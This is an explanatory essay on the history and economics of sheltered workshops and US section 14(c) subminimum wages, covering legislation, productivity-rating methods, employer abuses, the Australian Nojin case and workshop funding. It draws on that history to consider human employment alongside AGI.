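# What the history of sheltered employment and subminimum wages implies for human work alongside AGI

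## Sheltered work, subminimum wages and the question AGI raises

Sheltered employment is work that charities, governments and companies organise for disabled people outside the ordinary labour market. It usually takes place in a sheltered workshop, where disabled people work under special supervision, mostly alongside other disabled people. Many American workshops pay less than the minimum wage under section 14(c) of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 statute that established the federal minimum wage. The Department of Labor issues permits, called 14(c) certificates, that let employers pay disabled workers according to how much they produce. An employer must hold a certificate before paying a subminimum wage, and a worker cannot agree privately to give up the minimum.

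The main alternative is supported employment, in which an agency places a disabled person in an ordinary job at an ordinary wage, and a job coach gives continuing help. American law calls this kind of job competitive integrated employment, which means that it pays at least the minimum wage and that the person works alongside colleagues without disabilities.

For about ninety years, governments, charities and employers have kept people in work even though their output did not earn a living wage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically useful work at least as well as people, could put far more people in that position if it did most jobs better and more cheaply than most humans.

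### The workers and what they did

The 1940 regulations defined a sheltered workshop as a nonprofit charity that ran a recognised rehabilitation programme and gave people paid work or some other educational or therapeutic activity. A workshop was therefore both an employer and a treatment provider, and much of the later dispute over wages comes from that double role.

*Special Minimum Wage Program* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the system in detail near its height. GAO surveyed certificate holders and visited eight work sites. Workshops, which American agencies now usually call work centers or community rehabilitation programs, made up 84 percent of the employers and employed about 95 percent of the workers. Ordinary businesses, such as fast-food restaurants and grocery stores, employed less than 1 percent. GAO estimated that 74 percent of the workshops'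 subminimum-wage workers had an intellectual or other developmental disability as their main impairment, and that 46 percent had more than one disability. Most were between 25 and 54. About 86 percent worked part-time, and more than half had been at the same workshop for five years or longer.

Earlier workshops served a different mix of people. The Department of Labor's *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2024) reports that people with intellectual or developmental disabilities made up about a third of workshop clients in 1967 and about 90 percent of workers on subminimum wages by August 2021. When Congress debated the exemption in the 1930s, members talked about manufacturers and small businessmen, and officials expected certificates to cover a wide range of physical disabilities. Evidence from the early decades is therefore about people whose impairments often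 differed from those of workers still on subminimum wages.

The work was mostly simple and manual. In the 2001 survey, 77 percent of workshops offered light assembly and 67 percent offered grounds maintenance or cleaning. Fewer offered office work, food service or laundry. Workers at one site in Illinois put together small plastic car parts, and workers at a site in New York snapped together lint removers. A California workshop sent crews to look after the restrooms at public beaches. Most of these jobs came through contracts with government agencies and private companies.

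The director of a Virginia workshop told GAO that companies often contracted out production steps that would not have been cost-effective to automate. A manager in California said that small firms used the workshop for trial runs of new products, before they knew what production would cost. Such work lasts only as long as machines are expensive to set up for small or irregular jobs. Decades earlier, in its 1967 report to Congress, the Labor Department had complained that workshops put people on outmoded equipment, or on jobs that industry had automated long before, and then judged their worth by their output. Part of the measured productivity gap between disabled workers and experienced workers without disabilities was therefore due to differences in their equipment.

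### The wage floor, 1933 to 1986

*Treatment of Workers with Disabilities Under Section 14(c)*, a history for the Congressional Research Service (Whittaker 2007), traces the legal idea of a subminimum wage to the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, an early New Deal law under which industries adopted codes with minimum pay rates. In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered that people whose age or disability limited their earning capacity could do light work below the code rate if they had a certificate. Each certificate recorded the worker's disability, work history and proposed wage, with a space for a doctor's estimate, because officials feared that employers would pass off ordinary workers as disabled. Ordinary firms had to pay workers with certificates at least 75 percent of the industry minimum and could fill no more than 5 percent of their jobs with them, while sheltered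 workshops set their own minimum rates.

The Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in May 1935. Three years later the Fair Labor Standards Act brought the certificates back. It lets the government allow lower wages only "to the extent necessary to prevent curtailment of opportunities for employment," a condition that still applies.

People disagreed from the start about who would count as less productive. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins included among "substandard workers" people who fell short of normal production because of illness, age "or something else". Some witnesses argued that Southern workers were slower and should come under the exemption. Others saw the exemption as a way to underpay Black workers, as they said had happened under the Recovery Act. The official in charge of the new law answered that slowness or inexperience alone would not qualify anyone for a certificate;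 the worker had to have a disability within the meaning of the act. Congress and the law's administrators thus considered a lower wage for anyone who produced less, but limited it to people with an impairment.

The 1938 statute contained no wage floor. The administrator set one at 75 percent of the minimum wage, which was then 25 cents an hour, but applied it only to ordinary industry. In sheltered workshops, pay followed earning capacity with no lower limit, because he feared that a fixed rate would disrupt the charities' rehabilitation work. Short accounts tend to omit this distinction. The timeline entry in the Department of Labor's *Fair Labor Standards Act Section 14(c)*, for instance, gives a single floor of 75 percent that fell to 50 percent in 1966. The floor did fall for ordinary firms, but workshops, where most certificate workers would end up, got their first statutory floor that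 year.

That floor came out of a more ambitious plan. In 1965 Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon proposed to raise moderately disabled workers to the full minimum wage over three years and to guarantee severely disabled workers half of it. Employers of disabled people called the plan unrealistic and predicted that severely disabled people would lose their jobs. The National Federation of the Blind, an organisation of blind people, supported it. Congress settled on 50 percent of the minimum wage for both ordinary firms and workshops, but exempted a new category, the "work activities center", meant for people whose impairments made their productive capacity "inconsequential".

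Many workshops used that opening. Whittaker recounts that within a year the Labor Department observed workshops turning themselves into work activities centers instead of raising wages. The number of centers rose from 513 in 1968 to 3,656 in 1981. Regular workshops also increased in those years, from 686 to 1,854, so relabelling cannot explain all of the growth. But because employers could escape the wage floor by changing category, it protected fewer people than Congress had intended.

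In 1974 Congress moved the provision to section 14(c), which gave the certificates their present name. In 1986 it abolished the separate categories and the wage floor. Since then the only standard has been the commensurate wage, which is the local wage for the job multiplied by the worker's measured productivity. Workshop managers had asked for the change, arguing that the rules stigmatised the most severely disabled people by keeping them apart from more productive colleagues, and that the paperwork served no purpose. James Gashel of the National Federation of the Blind replied that the repeal would lower wages.

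Workers got a right of appeal in exchange. A worker, parent or guardian could ask the Labor Department to review a wage, and the employer would have to justify it. At a hearing in 1994, Representative Austin Murphy, who had sponsored the House version of the 1986 law, noted that few people had used the procedure. Gashel said this was because the employer controlled the work, did the measuring and kept the file, so a worker who complained was almost certain to lose.

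Whittaker also observes that from 1934 onward officials took advice on these wages from charities and rehabilitation agencies, which were also the employers. Nobody on the Recovery Act's workshop committee appears to have represented the workers.

### The attempt to end certificates

Federal law on subminimum wages barely changed for almost thirty years after 1986. A 2014 statute added preconditions, which have been in force since 2016. People aged 24 or younger must complete steps to prepare for ordinary employment, including applying for vocational rehabilitation, before an employer may pay them a subminimum wage. Workers of every age who earn subminimum wages must receive regular career counselling.

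On 4 December 2024 the Department of Labor proposed to end the certificates. It would have issued no new ones and let existing holders continue for up to three years. Under the 1938 condition, certificates are lawful only where they are necessary to protect job opportunities, and the Department had tentatively concluded that they no longer were. It cited the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which bans discrimination and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, and the growth of training and job support. Nearly half the states had banned or limited subminimum wages, and employers were giving up their certificates voluntarily. The proposal concerned only the rate of pay and would not have closed any workshop or moved any worker.

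Disabled people, their families, service providers and members of Congress were among those who submitted more than 17,000 comments. Supporters called subminimum pay discriminatory and outdated, and said every disabled worker had a right to the minimum wage. Opponents warned that workshops would close or shrink, cutting their other services, and that some people who could not hold an ordinary job would be left without work. They also argued that workers should be free to choose.

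The Department of Labor, by then under a new administration, withdrew the proposal on 7 July 2025. Its *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2025) argues mainly that only Congress could remove the Secretary of Labor's duty to provide for certificates, because the statute says the Secretary "shall" do so. The Department also disputed the evidence from state bans, which it said might show only that legislatures had accepted some job losses in return for higher wages. It took the tens of thousands of people still working under certificates as a sign of continuing need, and noted that commenters on all sides had stressed the money and support a transition would take.

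Neither document settles the factual question. The 2024 argument is weakened because a fall in the number of certificates does not show where the workers went. The 2025 argument also has a gap, because an employer may keep paying a lower wage whether or not the job depends on it. Better evidence has to come from places that ended subminimum wages and tracked the workers afterwards.

*Cotton bill would drop pre-employment requirements for young adults* (Walsh, 2026), a report on a local news site in Texarkana, describes the latest bill in Congress on subminimum wages, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced on 15 July 2026. It would let anyone aged 18 or over choose a subminimum-wage job without first completing the steps that the 2014 law requires. The head of a Texarkana workshop backed the bill, saying the requirements had prevented school leavers from starting in its training programme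 when they were eager to do so. Disability rights groups have defended the requirements, arguing that few people who enter a workshop ever leave for ordinary work.

### How many workers

The number of people working under certificates has fallen steeply since the start of the century, though the counting method has changed over that period. The 2001 estimate combined GAO's survey with government records for hospitals and schools. For 2010 and 2019, GAO's *Subminimum Wage Program* (2023) used Labor Department data. Newer figures, such as those in the department's *WHD FY25 Annual 14(c) Report to Congress*, add up the numbers employers reported in their applications to the Wage and Hour Division (WHD), which issues the certificates.

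| Date | Workers under certificates | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 163,000 | Official testimony; sheltered workshops only | Whittaker |
| Mid-1990s | about 241,000 | Labor Department report; rehabilitation centers only | Whittaker |
| 2001 | about 424,000 | Survey of employers, plus government records | GAO |
| 2010 | about 296,000 | Analysis of Labor Department data | GAO |
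| 2019 | about 122,000 | Analysis of Labor Department data | GAO |
| May 2024 | 40,579 | Employers' reports, issued certificates | Department of Labor |
| October 2025 | 35,534 | Employers' reports, issued certificates | Department of Labor |
| June 2026 | about 31,270 | Journalist's tally of the Department's list | Walsh |

The jump between the mid-1990s and 2001 is probably partly an artefact, since GAO found at the time that the Labor Department's worker numbers were inaccurate. In the recent figures, each employer reports how many people it paid a subminimum wage in the last completed quarter before it applied, so entries on the same list refer to different months. Nobody verifies the figures, the total excludes employers with pending applications, and the Department warns that the list is not a census. But the last three rows share a method, and they show a fall of almost a quarter in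 about two years. The decline continued after the Department had abandoned its plan to end the programme.

### The question

Throughout this history, disabled workers were compared with other people. A subminimum wage certificate used an experienced worker without a disability as the standard, and the law assumed that most people would meet it. AGI would replace that worker as the standard, and most people might then fall below it. People dispute whether this would put all workers in a position like that of disabled workers, and disabled people have their own reasons to object to the comparison.

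Still, the cases share a basic economic problem. When the sale of a worker's output does not cover the full cost of employing them, including their wage, someone has to bear the shortfall. A subminimum wage reduces the shortfall by paying the worker less. Governments have also reserved contracts for workshops, made employers fill quotas, subsidised wages and paid for job coaches, all of which shift the cost to someone other than the worker. If machines outperform most people at most work, do any of these arrangements show how people could stay employed, and who would pay for it?

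## How pay was set by measured output

The commensurate wage comes from one multiplication:

commensurate wage = prevailing wage × productivity rating

The prevailing wage is what experienced workers without disabilities earn nearby for essentially the same job. The productivity rating is the disabled worker's output as a percentage of those workers' output. The employer works out both numbers.

### The calculation

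A firm whose staff are mostly not disabled can take the prevailing wage from its own payroll. A workshop has to ask comparable firms in the area what they pay, and it must ask at least three if there are that many. The prevailing wage cannot be an entry-level rate or fall below the minimum wage, according to the US Department of Labor's *Terms and conditions of special minimum wage certificates*.

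The employer then sets a standard for the job. The US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #39E* (2008) explains how to do this for hourly work. The employer writes down the minimum quantity and quality, and times an experienced worker without a disability doing every part of the job. The Department recommends, but does not require, averaging the times of three such workers, because experienced workers differ in pace. The employer then times the disabled worker at the same job. Neither person should be tired or new to the work, and the employer may not mark anyone down for appearance, lateness or poor social skills.

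In GAO's example, a worker who is 50 percent as productive as the standard earns $3.00 an hour when the prevailing wage is $6.00.

The Department accepts two ways of accounting for quality in a worker's rating. Suppose an experienced worker cleans a row of mirrors in 20 minutes and leaves no streaks, while a disabled worker takes 30 minutes, leaves streaks on a quarter of the mirrors, and needs another 10 minutes to fix them. Under the rework method, the time spent fixing mistakes counts, so the disabled worker's rating is 20 ÷ 40, or 50 percent, and the wage is again $3.00. Under the "90/10" method, quantity counts for 90 percent of the rating and quality for 10 percent. The worker scores 66.7 percent for quantity (20 ÷ 30) and 75 percent for quality, which combine to 67.5 percent, and the wage is $4.05, about a third more than under the rework method.

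Most assembly work pays by the piece. The employer sets the piece rate by dividing the prevailing hourly wage by the number of pieces an experienced worker would finish in an hour. US Department of Labor regulations generally require an allowance of at least 15 percent, or nine to ten minutes an hour, for rest and unavoidable delays. If the experienced worker fits one part a minute, a ten-minute allowance lowers the standard from 60 parts an hour to 50. At a prevailing wage of $6.00 an hour, the rate is 12 cents a part, so someone who fits 25 parts in an hour earns $3.00.

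Employers must rate hourly workers within their first month, then at least every six months, and again whenever the job or the method changes. A worker who does several jobs can have a different wage for each. If one hourly rate covers several tasks, the employer averages the ratings, weighted by the time each task takes. An employer may not enter a zero for a task the worker never does, since that would lower the pay for the tasks the worker does.

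A correctly calculated commensurate wage makes the wage cost of each piece the same whoever produces it, but other costs still differ. Someone working at half speed occupies the bench for twice as long per piece and may need closer supervision. At a California workshop that GAO visited, most workers shared a supervisor with 14 others, but one unit had a supervisor for every four workers. The rating does not include these costs, so it overstates a worker's net output, which is the value of what the worker produces minus the cost of supervision, materials, space and correction. A workshop could therefore pay the correct commensurate wage and still lose money on the work.

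### Ratings and wages

In GAO's 2001 survey, workshops rated an estimated 70 percent of their subminimum-wage workers as less than half as productive as workers without disabilities, and 41 percent as less than a quarter as productive. The federal minimum wage was then $5.15 an hour, but more than half of these workers earned less than $2.50, and 23 percent earned less than $1.00.

These figures are rough because managers could not readily count how many workers fell into each band. GAO instead asked them to choose from answers such as "few", "some" and "about half", and based its estimates on their answers. The ratings came from the employers, and in most cases the Labor Department had never verified them.

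Pay depended on the prevailing wage for the job as well as the worker's rating. Of the workshops GAO visited, the one in Texas had the highest average rating, 42 percent. But the one in Virginia paid the highest average wage, $3.74 an hour, because many of its jobs were under federal service contracts with a much higher prevailing wage.

From August 2019 to December 2021, workers earned an average of $4.15 an hour, according to GAO's analysis of the wages that employers reported when they applied to renew their certificates. More than half earned less than $3.50, and about 14 percent earned at least the federal minimum of $7.25. GAO could analyse only the 62 percent of applications that the Department had approved by the end of the period, so the figures may not represent the other employers. The lowest-paid workers were mostly on piece rates and worked alongside other disabled people. The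 Washington Post's *Some disabled workers in the U.S. make pennies per hour. It's legal* (2024) reports wages as low as 25 cents an hour.

Typical pay hardly changed in two decades relative to the federal minimum wage. In both periods, more than half the workers earned less than about 49 percent of that minimum.

### Employers that measure and pay

An employer that rates its own workers saves money whenever it rates them too low. *The Wage and Hour Division's Administration of Special Minimum Wages* (2001), a report by the US Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found serious errors at four of the ten certificate holders its auditors visited. The auditors chose the ten to cover different kinds of employer, so the result does not estimate the national error rate.

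One of the four was a home for people with severe mental illness, which had traditionally paid its residents $1.00 to $1.25 an hour for jobs such as washing dishes. To renew its certificate, it had to submit productivity studies, which showed it should have been paying an average of $2.00. The home submitted the studies, received the certificate and kept paying its old rates. A high school started every student at $2.50 without measuring anyone's output.

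A religious charity's thrift store started recovering alcoholics at half the prevailing wage and added 25 cents an hour each week as long as they stayed sober. The charity was using low pay as an incentive to stay sober, but the law allowed low pay only where a disability reduced output. The charity did not believe that alcoholism made these workers less productive, and its recovering truck drivers did as much work as other drivers.

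The most troubling case was a company that employed about 50 people with intellectual disabilities at a turkey-processing plant and ran the group home where they lived. Each worker received $60 to $65 a month in cash, plus meals, lodging and other services. The company reported average earnings of $5.65 an hour, which was above the minimum wage. It calculated that figure by dividing all its expenses connected with the workers by the hours they worked. The expenses included the salaries of the two owners, building supplies for a retirement home, and $60,000 a year to recover the cost of improvements to the group home in the 1970s. The Labor Department did not question the figure.

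The Department had little chance of catching such cases, because it mostly checked paperwork. Six people ran the programme for the whole country, and they did no on-site monitoring in 1999. The violation they recorded most often that year was rounding a piece rate incorrectly, and they ordered back pay of as little as one cent for a worker.

### Workers with nowhere else to go

Few workshop employees could look for a better offer if their employer underrated them, as workers in an ordinary labour market can. GAO estimated that only about 5 percent left for a job in the community in 2000, and some of those jobs may also have paid less than the minimum wage.

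An employer that does not have to compete for workers can pay them less than their output is worth. In principle the commensurate wage limits this power, because it is a minimum based on the prevailing wage at firms that do compete for them. But the employer chooses which firms to survey and, as Gashel complained to Congress, controls the work and the measuring, so the protection depends on someone else checking. The workers were badly placed to do that. The Labor Department's handbook for its investigators, *Employment of Workers with Disabilities at Subminimum Wages under Section 14(c)* (2016), warns that many "have little knowledge of their rights" or may be unable to exercise them.

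The California workshop competed with at least two other training and employment providers for every new client. Clients could therefore choose a provider, but the providers did not have to compete on wages.

### The Nojin case

Australia also pays many disabled workers a percentage of a standard wage. Australian Disability Enterprises, the successors to sheltered workshops, could choose among several methods of assessment. About half used the Business Services Wage Assessment Tool, according to the Department of Social Services. Two men with intellectual disabilities, Michael Nojin and Gordon Prior, argued that the tool discriminated against people like them. They lost at trial but won on appeal in the Federal Court, by two judges to one, in *Nojin v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012).

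Timed output made up half of the score, and Nojin and Prior did not object to that half. The other half came from eight "competencies", each worth 6.25 percent of the full wage, which assessors tested partly by interview. A worker who failed one critical item scored zero for the whole competency. Nojin scored zero for communication because he could not adequately tell the assessor which workplace meetings he attended or what they were for, although his manager testified that he took part in them satisfactorily. Prior, who is legally blind, lost marks for not making equipment checks that his supervisor made for him.

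Four of the eight competencies were supposed to be specific to the industry. If assessors could not find four that applied to a job, the worker got a zero for each missing one. Only one applied to Prior's job, and he failed it along with all four general competencies. This halved his productivity score of just over 50 percent.

Richard Giles, one of the tool's designers, defended it in court. He said that measuring productivity alone failed to reward skill, flexibility and a person's worth to the organisation, and that employers expected these competencies of anyone on full pay. Trade unions and employers' groups also supported the tool. But Giles agreed under cross-examination that workers without disabilities in comparable jobs had only 2.8 industry competencies on average. Under the tool, they too would have earned less than the full wage.

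That admission mattered to Justice Buchanan, who wrote the main judgment. The standard wage was for basic manual work, and workers who earned it did not have to take such a test. He concluded that the tool compared Nojin and Prior with a theoretical idea rather than an actual worker on that wage. He also inferred that its designers had adjusted it so that it could not produce higher pay than a simple measure of output would. The first trial had produced an average wage of A$6.11 an hour, which the designers considered too high. They raised the standard for competencies, and the next trial produced A$4.13.

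The tool stayed in use for a time after the ruling. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Notice of Grant of a Temporary Exemption* (2014) gave the government and the enterprises 12 more months of protection from parts of the discrimination law. Workers later received payments under the Australian Parliament's *Business Services Wage Assessment Tool Payment Scheme Act 2015*.

### The person and the job

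The commensurate wage combines a claim about fairness, that pay should match output, with a claim about measurement, that a rating shows how productive a person is. Someone can accept one and reject the other, as Phil Tuckerman did as an expert witness in the Nojin case. Tuckerman, who ran a service that placed people with intellectual disabilities in ordinary jobs, attacked the competency tests but defended pay by output. He told the court that anyone who produced 100 widgets should get the same as anyone else who produced 100.

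The US Department of Labor handbook similarly says that under certificates, the standard for pay is the same for everyone, even if the amount is not. But most hourly workers are not paid by that standard. A slow cashier without a disability might lose the job, but until then the employer must pay at least the full minimum wage. Only people whose disability affects their work on the job can be paid less, and officials have not always kept to that limit. The handbook describes states that automatically labelled welfare recipients "learning disabled" if they had not found a private-sector job within a set time, often six weeks. Some of these states then placed them in workshops that paid subminimum wages, although being out of work is not in itself a disability under the law.

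The claim about measurement is harder to defend. Nojin's productivity rating fell from 27.48 percent in May 2005 to 16.54 percent that August, after his employer had him spend less time feeding a shredder and more on the harder task of preparing documents for it. Prior took 14 minutes and 10 seconds to mow a patch of lawn that his supervisor mowed in 9 minutes. He later took an ordinary job at a dry cleaner's, where he was an excellent employee and earned about five times his assessed wage. Dropping the competency tests would only have doubled his assessed wage, so most of the increase came from changing jobs.

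Equipment also affects a worker's rating. At an Illinois workshop that GAO visited, some people struggled to clip plastic car parts together by hand until supervisors built a lever for them. A Texas workshop made a wooden jig so that workers could attach couplings in the right place without measuring. Under the regulations, the person who sets the standard must use the same tools and method as the disabled workers. This partly protects workers from the effects of old machinery, which slows everybody down, but not from those of a workstation that suits one person's hands or eyesight and not another's. If nobody builds the lever, the worker gets a lower rating and less pay. The worker may then have a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act, because a certificate does not excuse an employer from making reasonable accommodations.

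A rating of 30 percent therefore describes one person doing one job with a particular set of tools. Some people might score low in any job open to them, but finding out would require testing them in many kinds of work, and most workshops offered only a few kinds.

Workers are always rated against another person, so a machine that did the job ten times faster would not change anyone's rating, though there might soon be no experienced workers left to set the prevailing wage.

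## Who paid for a sheltered workshop

Net output, what the work is worth after the costs of supervision, materials, space and correction, is the money available for wages. If the wages are higher, the difference is the shortfall:

shortfall = wages − net output

Suppose a group of workers has a net output of $50,000 a year. If their wages total $40,000, the work pays for itself. If their wages total $70,000, someone else must cover the $20,000 shortfall. Net output can also be negative, when supervision and materials cost more than the product sells for. The work would then lose money even if nobody received a wage.

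### One workshop's accounts

GAO's 2001 report has enough figures to calculate both amounts for a workshop in New York. The workshop earned about $275,000 from production contracts and spent about $690,000 on supervisors, support staff, materials and other direct costs, not counting certificate workers' wages. GAO did not name the workshop in this example, but it visited two in New York, and only one earned close to $275,000 from contracts. That workshop paid its certificate workers $76,765 a year, and GAO calculated that the same hours would have cost $289,224 at the federal minimum wage.

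| | At the wages paid | At the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $275,000 | $275,000 |
| Staff, materials and other direct costs | $690,000 | $690,000 |
| Net output | −$415,000 | −$415,000 |
| Certificate workers' wages | $76,765 | $289,224 |
| Shortfall | about $492,000 | about $704,000 |

The workshop was about $415,000 short before it paid its certificate workers anything. Paying them the minimum wage would have made its shortfall 43 percent larger, so the low wage closed about 30 percent of the gap the workshop would have had at the minimum wage. If the workers had earned nothing, 59 percent of that gap would have remained.

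GAO's projection implies about 56,000 hours of work a year, or about 27 full-time jobs. For each of those hours, the workshop sold $4.90 worth of output, paid $1.37 in wages and spent $12.29 on everything else. Public debate about workshops has mostly been about the wages.

A lower wage can make up for low output only while the output is worth more than the cost of supervising and correcting the work. Below that point, the employer loses money even at a wage of zero, so the job lasts only as long as someone else pays for it. The same would be true of anyone whose output lost most of its value because machines had made it cheap.

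State and county agencies and donors covered all but about $43,000 of the workshop's shortfall. Contracts made up 38 percent of its income, so its total income was about $724,000. The agencies provided 36 percent of that, or about $259,000, and donors gave 26 percent, or about $190,000. Rounding in the figures or a loss that year could explain the remaining $43,000.

### Seven ways to fund a workshop

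Nationally, workshops received 46 percent of their funds from state and county agencies, mostly as grants and reimbursements for support services, and 35 percent from production contracts. Retail sales, investments and other sources supplied most of the rest. Donations made up only 2 percent, so the New York workshop depended on donors far more than most.

The workshops behind these averages were very different. The table below covers the seven whose finances GAO examined. Its last column shows the extra payroll GAO projected if each workshop paid the minimum wage, as a share of that workshop's total income.

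| Workshop | Income | From contracts | From state and county agencies | Extra payroll as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $19.0m | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| Texas | $13.3m | 21% | 4% | 2% |
| California | $3.9m | 18% | 63% | 10% |
| Georgia | $3.0m | 0.4% | 97% | 3% |
| Illinois | $2.6m | 16% | 81% | 11% |
| New York, first | $0.7m | 6% | 69% | 17% |
| New York, second | $0.7m | 38% | 36% | about 30% |

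The Virginia workshop was close to an ordinary contractor. The Texas one made 61 percent of its income from retail sales. The Georgia one was a publicly funded day service that also offered a little paid work. Its contracts brought in only about $12,000 a year, and its certificate workers, whose average productivity rating was 11 percent, earned $9,787 between them.

The second New York workshop, used in the worked example, was also the one where paying the minimum wage would have hurt most. Across all seven workshops, it would have added about $2.2 million to payrolls, or 5 percent of their combined income. (For California, GAO used the state minimum of $6.25 an hour instead of the federal $5.15.) That makes the subminimum wage look like a small part of workshop finance, but the larger organisations' income may include activities that employed no certificate workers, which would make the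 percentage misleadingly low. A charity with no spare money may also be unable to find another 5 percent. Managers told GAO that without certificates they would need more money to keep operating at the same level.

GAO chose the sites to cover a range of locations and disabilities, so they are not a representative sample, but they show that no single payer kept all workshops open. Cutting county grants would have closed the Georgia workshop but barely affected the one in Texas.

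### What the customers were buying

Some governments bought from workshops outside ordinary competition, through what were known as reserved contracts. Private customers had no duty to buy from workshops and did so when it was cheaper or more convenient than the alternatives. For the jobs that the Virginia director described, the alternative was a machine that would have cost more than it saved.

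A machine pays for itself only if the order is large enough. Suppose a machine costs $50,000 to build and set up, and then makes each part for 10 cents less than a workshop charges. The customer recovers the cost after 500,000 parts, so for an order of 100,000 it is cheaper to have people do the work by hand. If the workshop can cut its price by 5 cents, the machine saves only 5 cents a part, and the customer doesn't recover the cost until a million parts.

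Low wages, grants and donations all let workshops charge less, so people could keep a wider range of jobs. Some of the benefit may also have gone to customers. The New York workshop's contracts covered only about 36 percent of its costs, including wages. Its customers may still have paid as much as a more efficient supplier would have charged. But any company that did get a lower price shared in a subsidy meant for disabled people.

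The trial runs that a California manager described filled the same niche for a different reason. A small firm with a new product does not know how many it will sell, so buying equipment early is a risk. The workshop bore none of that risk, but it could lose the job if the product sold well enough to justify a machine.

If a general-purpose robot could switch from lint removers to car parts without new tooling, setting up a machine for each task would cost almost nothing. Small orders would then be worth automating, and the people who fill them by hand would have to compete with the robot's running cost on every part.

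### Workers, taxpayers and families

The New York workshop's certificate workers earned about $212,000 a year less than they would have at the minimum wage. Compared with that wage, which the law guaranteed almost everyone else, they were among the workshop's largest funders, although they were paid at least as much as their work brought in after costs. Some certificate workers elsewhere were also paid less than the law required. When the Labor Department later investigated a random sample of employers, it found that they owed back wages to 11% of certificate workers, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. Most of the violations concerned piece rates.

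Low pay was tolerable partly because most of these workers had another income. At each of the six workshops that gave GAO information about federal disability benefits, at least half of the certificate workers received some. One of the two main cash programmes, Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), goes to people with a sufficient work record of their own or, in some cases, a parent's, and paid an average of $787 a month at the end of 2000. The other, Supplemental Security Income (SSI), goes to disabled people with little income or savings, and paid working-age adults an average of $412. Average monthly earnings were below the SSDI average at all six workshops and below the SSI average at five. Someone working full-time at the New York workshop's average wage would have earned about $237 a month. Taxpayers were therefore supporting many workers through both the workshop's services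 and their benefits.

Benefit rules reduced the gain from earning more. The Social Security Administration generally ignores the first $85 of an SSI recipient's monthly earnings and cuts the benefit by $1 for every $2 above that. If the full-time New York worker had been raised to the minimum wage, monthly earnings would have risen by about $656 and SSI would have fallen by about $328. Disability Insurance has a sharper limit, because earnings above a set monthly amount can end the payment altogether after a trial period. Most certificate workers earned too little for either rule to cost them much, so they had the most benefits to lose from a large raise.

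Under the SSI rule, higher wages also reduce federal benefit payments. If every certificate worker at the New York workshop had been on SSI, the federal government could have recovered up to about half of the additional $212,000 in wages. The workshop would still have had to pay the full amount. A reform can therefore force an employer to close even if it costs the public much less than it costs the employer, unless the government passes its savings on to the employer.

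Some families worried more about losing health insurance than about losing cash, because people on SSI often also get Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes. For a 2021 report on moves from certificate jobs to ordinary ones, GAO interviewed 12 experts and officials from five states. Eight of these 17 interviewees or groups put the fear of losing benefits among the most important influences. Families worried that if a new job failed, the person could not quickly get the old benefits back. One expert thought the danger was smaller than many families believed, because people with the most significant disabilities seldom earn enough to lose their health coverage, and special rules protect many who do. A mistaken fear could still keep someone in a workshop as effectively as a real penalty, though the interviews cannot show how many people turned down better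 jobs for this reason.

Families also contributed directly, mostly by providing a home. According to State of the States' *State Data Trends* (University of Kansas, 2025), 72 percent of Americans with intellectual or developmental disabilities, about 5.5 million people including children, lived with a family caregiver in 2023. Public programmes to support such families cost $11.1 billion that year and reached about 603,000 people, or roughly one for every nine living with family, according to KU Life Span Institute's *KU study tracks 43 years of intellectual and developmental disability funding trends*. In 2001 a quarter of workshops neither provided housing nor helped workers find it. Nearly all provided or arranged transport, but someone still had to get workers ready and be at home when they returned.

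In exchange, families got dependable hours. Interviewees told GAO in 2021 that caregivers planned their own commitments around the workshop's schedule. They also said that ordinary jobs, which often start with only a few hours a week, could leave caregivers to cover much of the day. Parents had founded many of the workshops.

### The price of care

Workshop supervisors also looked after people, and someone might have had to pay for that care even without the assembly work, so it would be unfair to count the New York workshop's entire $492,000 shortfall as a loss on its products. In GAO's 2001 survey, 82 percent of workshops themselves taught daily living skills, 87 percent offered help with behaviour and 47 percent provided personal care. Workshops in California and Texas held classes on communication and managing money. One in New York taught its workers, many of them blind, to shop, use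 a bank and eat in restaurants.

Economists call this joint production, because the same staff produce goods and care in the same hours. When a supervisor calms a distressed worker and helps them back to the bench, the time is part care and part production, and there is no objectively correct way to divide the supervisor's salary between the two. We can still calculate the result under different assumptions. GAO reported the New York workshop's other costs only as a total of $690,000. If 80 percent of that went on staff, the staff cost $552,000.

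| Share of staff cost counted as care | Net output | Shortfall at the wages paid | Shortfall at the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$415,000 | $492,000 | $704,000 |
| Half | −$139,000 | $216,000 | $428,000 |
| Three-quarters | −$1,000 | $78,000 | $290,000 |
| All | $137,000 | none (surplus of $60,000) | $152,000 |

Half is a plausible share because it comes to $276,000, close to the roughly $259,000 that state and county agencies were paying this workshop. At most workshops, such payments were mainly for support services. If the share was half, the work still lost money before wages, but the shortfall at the wages actually paid was less than half the original figure.

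At the minimum wage, every row has a shortfall. Wages alone would have come to $289,000, slightly more than the workshop's sales, so sales would not have covered costs even if supervision and materials had been free.

Counting staff costs as care strengthens the case for public funding but weakens the case for low pay. If all of the staff cost was care, the workers produced $137,000 more than the cost of materials and other expenses, and they were paid only $77,000 of it. A workshop that describes a supervisor's salary as care in a grant application cannot reasonably also count it as a production cost to justify low wages.

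### Care without the job

The argument also assumes that someone would have paid for the care if the work had stopped. Today Medicaid would usually pay. In 2023 GAO, citing the Institute for Community Inclusion, a research centre in Boston, described Medicaid as the largest federal source of money for day and employment services for people with developmental disabilities. Braddock (2004) reported in *Trends & Milestones* that Medicaid's role was already growing around the time of the 2001 survey. Some of the money that workshops received from state and county agencies therefore probably came from Medicaid originally. According to State of the States, Medicaid accounted for about $87 billion of the $105 billion that governments spent on all services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in 2023.

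Medicaid can pay for care by the hour, whatever the person produces. A rate table from LEAD Center, an American policy centre on disability employment, lists $12.20 an hour under one Alabama programme for training in a facility that prepares people for work. The rate is from a different state and a later period, so it cannot be used to estimate what care cost in New York. But it is an explicit price for something the New York workshop had to fund from grants, gifts and sales.

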